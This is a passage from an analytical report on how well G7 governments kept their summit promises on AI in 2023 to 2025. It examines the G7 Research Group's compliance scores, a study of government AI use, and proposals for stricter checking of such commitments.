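The American score also required a difficult judgement. In January 2025 the new Trump administration repealed the Biden administration's main executive order on AI safety, and under the group's rule, cancelling relevant policies could lead to a score of −1. The analysts kept the United States at +1 because they thought the repeals did not directly undermine equal opportunities at work. That is defensible for a promise about jobs, but most of the actions behind the score were Biden's, and the 94% figure does not show that American AI policy changed direction halfway through the year.

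Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, scored two promises on AI: to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized companies adopt it, and to use it in building secure and affordable energy systems. Compliance with both reached 88%, up from 75% and 81% respectively in the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2026), after France improved on both and Germany on the first.

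The *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) covers 20 Hiroshima commitments, none of them specifically about AI. For comparison, the table includes the closest one, a promise to increase trust in the "digital ecosystem" and counter authoritarian approaches to it.

| | Digital trust, 2023 | AI at work, 2024 | AI for smaller companies, 2025 | AI for energy, 2025 |
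|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| France | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Germany | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Italy | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Japan | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| United States | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| European Union | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Score for this promise** | **94%** | **94%** | **88%** | **88%** |
| **Average for all 20 promises that year** | **96%** | **92%** | **80%** | **80%** |

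Compliance with the AI promises was above the average for all subjects in both 2024 and 2025, though by only two points in 2024. Kirton (2025), who directs the group, makes a bolder comparison in *G7 AI Governance*. He puts average compliance on AI at 92%, against 78% for all subjects since the G7 began, and concludes that what leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home".

That conclusion needs more evidence than Kirton offers. The 92% is an average of four assessments: 75% for a promise made in 2018, 100% for one from 2019, 94% for one from 2021 and 100% for one from 2023. The 2023 promise is not one of the 20 in the group's published report for that year. Adding the three assessed promises from 2024 and 2025 gives an average of about 91%, based on seven of roughly a hundred commitments on AI.

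The G7 Research Group puts compliance on digital subjects as a whole at 74%, slightly below its overall average. That figure may be a mistake, because the group also reports that the lowest score for any summit was 72% and several were above 90%.

The 2024 and 2025 promises that the group scored were also about using AI, not making frontier models safe. This is partly because leaders now make fewer promises about AI's risks. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments at the 2018 summit dealt with risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the Kananaskis statement. A score for how governments kept their summit promises can't cover the Hiroshima code, which deals with testing, because the code came out five months after the 2023 summit and asks companies to act.

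The Évian summit had no interim score by early December 2026. The interim report on Kananaskis covered the period to 28 December and appeared the following March, so the first Évian scores will probably come out in early 2027. The G7 Research Group (2026) thought that digital commitments made up a smaller share of the total at Évian than at Kananaskis but had more substance.

### What governments use AI for

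Another approach is to examine the software governments use rather than their announcements. At Kananaskis, G7 leaders promised to speed up the use of AI in the public sector to "enhance the quality of public services". Three months later, Zoe Brown, an intern at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, published an analysis of whether G7 governments' use of AI matched this aim.

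Brown searched government websites, AI companies' websites and news coverage, and found 57 AI applications in the seven countries. They ranged from facial recognition to software for processing documents. About two thirds were in public safety, defence and the military. The other sectors averaged about three each, and education had the fewest. Brown concluded that governments' stated intentions did not match their priorities. She worried that they were heading towards more surveillance, and found too little evidence that they were prioritising education, housing, health care or the environment.

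Brown asks a fair question, but the study can't show that governments broke their promise. A ministry can't buy and install much in three months, so most of these systems probably predate the summit. The pledge Brown examined also didn't set any particular share for schools or hospitals. Nearly half the applications were American, largely because the United States discloses more, while Canada, Germany and Italy had not published registers of the AI they use. Counting applications also gives a tool for one office the same weight as a system for a whole health service. Some of the security uses are mundane, as Brown acknowledges. The US Department of Homeland Security, for instance, uses AI to summarise documents.

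Brown's complaint about secrecy is stronger because it doesn't depend on having a complete list. American agencies sometimes disclosed a system's purpose but not its name. For one German military system, the supplier was public but the purpose was not. If outsiders can't find out which systems a government runs, they can't check whether it is using AI for better services or more surveillance.

The Toronto scores are little help in judging surveillance. When assessing the 2023 promise on digital trust, the analysts working with Hazra and Bisagni listed surveillance and biometric tracking among the tools of digital authoritarianism. They gave Britain +1 although its police were already scanning faces in public, so they evidently didn't regard that as acting against the promise.

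### Why a high score proves little

Vague promises are easier to keep than specific ones. In 2019 the leaders said they would "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", mainly by sharing research, and scored 100%. A year earlier they had promised retraining programmes, including some specifically for women and under-represented groups, and scored 75%. The gap was wider between two promises made at Kananaskis on subjects other than AI. The leaders scored 100% on "taking actions" to support biodiversity, but 31% on a promise to produce a roadmap for the trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria.

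Dobson, one of the group's own researchers, makes a similar point in *G7 France*, attributing high compliance on international development to cheap actions that leaders control directly. The pattern doesn't hold for energy, where Kokotsis, also in *G7 France*, found that ambitious and strongly worded commitments scored 86% and weakly worded ones 81%. Perhaps leaders use strong language when they already know they can deliver.

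As a result, governments also get credit for things they were going to do anyway. The group counts only actions taken after a summit, which excludes the oldest programmes but not policies that were years in the making and took effect after the summit. The evidence that the EU kept its June 2024 promise on AI at work includes the AI Act's entry into force that August, more than three years after the Commission proposed the law.

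Governments are even more generous when they report on themselves. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists what each member is doing to carry out the Kananaskis plan for smaller companies. Germany's entry includes spending since 2018, Britain's includes an action plan from January 2025, and Japan's includes a law passed that May, a month before the summit. The ministry openly describes the list as "existing and planned" initiatives. The list is a useful catalogue, but it is very weak evidence that the summit changed anything, because it includes work that began before the summit.

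A new promise can count as evidence that a government kept an earlier one. In December 2023 the G7 leaders renewed their commitment to discussing AI governance, and the analysts included this among Canada's actions on the May 2023 promise about digital trust. Under their rules a verbal commitment is only a weak action, so it could not have earned Canada full marks on its own.

The hardest problem is that nobody can observe what governments would have done without the promise. Most rich countries want their companies to adopt AI, whether or not they belong to the G7. Suppose analysts applied the Apulia rule to several similar countries that had made no such promise, and those countries averaged 85%. The promise might then explain only nine of the G7's 94 percentage points. Without such a comparison, Kirton's evidence can't show that governments acted because their leaders had promised to.

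The scores in the Toronto reports are still reasonable evidence that governments did something related to their promises. The analysts publish their rules and evidence, so readers can disagree with a score, and they invite corrections. They also find failures. Rudolph and MacKellar reported that the American average across all subjects fell from 95% to 75% between the interim and final reports on Apulia.

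### What a better check would need

Most of the improvements would have to start with how the promise is worded. In February 2023 CAIDP asked the G7 to set "actionable standards to measure progress" on its AI policies. When the G7 promised at Kananaskis to "sustain" investment in AI for smaller companies, for example, it could have named the programmes, stated how much each government spent in 2025 and promised to spend at least as much in 2026. Anyone with the budget documents could then check whether the promise was kept, without an analyst having to decide how many actions are enough to count.

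On the day they sign, governments should also publish what they are already doing and planning. Checkers could then give credit only for what governments added afterwards. The Canadian ministry's list would have made a good baseline if governments had compiled it before the summit.

The checkers could also improve their work. They could score every commitment on AI, or a random sample, so that the host's priorities didn't influence which ones were checked. Two people could score each member independently and publish how often they agreed, as Wang, Huang and colleagues did for companies' promises to the White House. The checkers could also score some countries outside the G7 by the same rules, and report the results for the countries that matter most to a promise separately from the average.

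Public documents will never be enough to check some promises. Brown recommends public registers of the AI that governments use, which would help with checking its use in schools, hospitals and much ordinary policing. An intelligence agency won't list its systems on a website, so checking them would take an independent body with legal access to secret information. Some democracies have such bodies, but none of the AI agreements assigns one to check an international promise.

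Governments may resist all this, since people can more easily see when a precise promise is broken. A score of 60% on a demanding commitment could still represent more progress than 94% on an easy one, but it would look worse in news coverage. An easy first step would be to record which of the nine governments that signed the Paris Call already have the whistleblowing channels they promised, and check again a year later.
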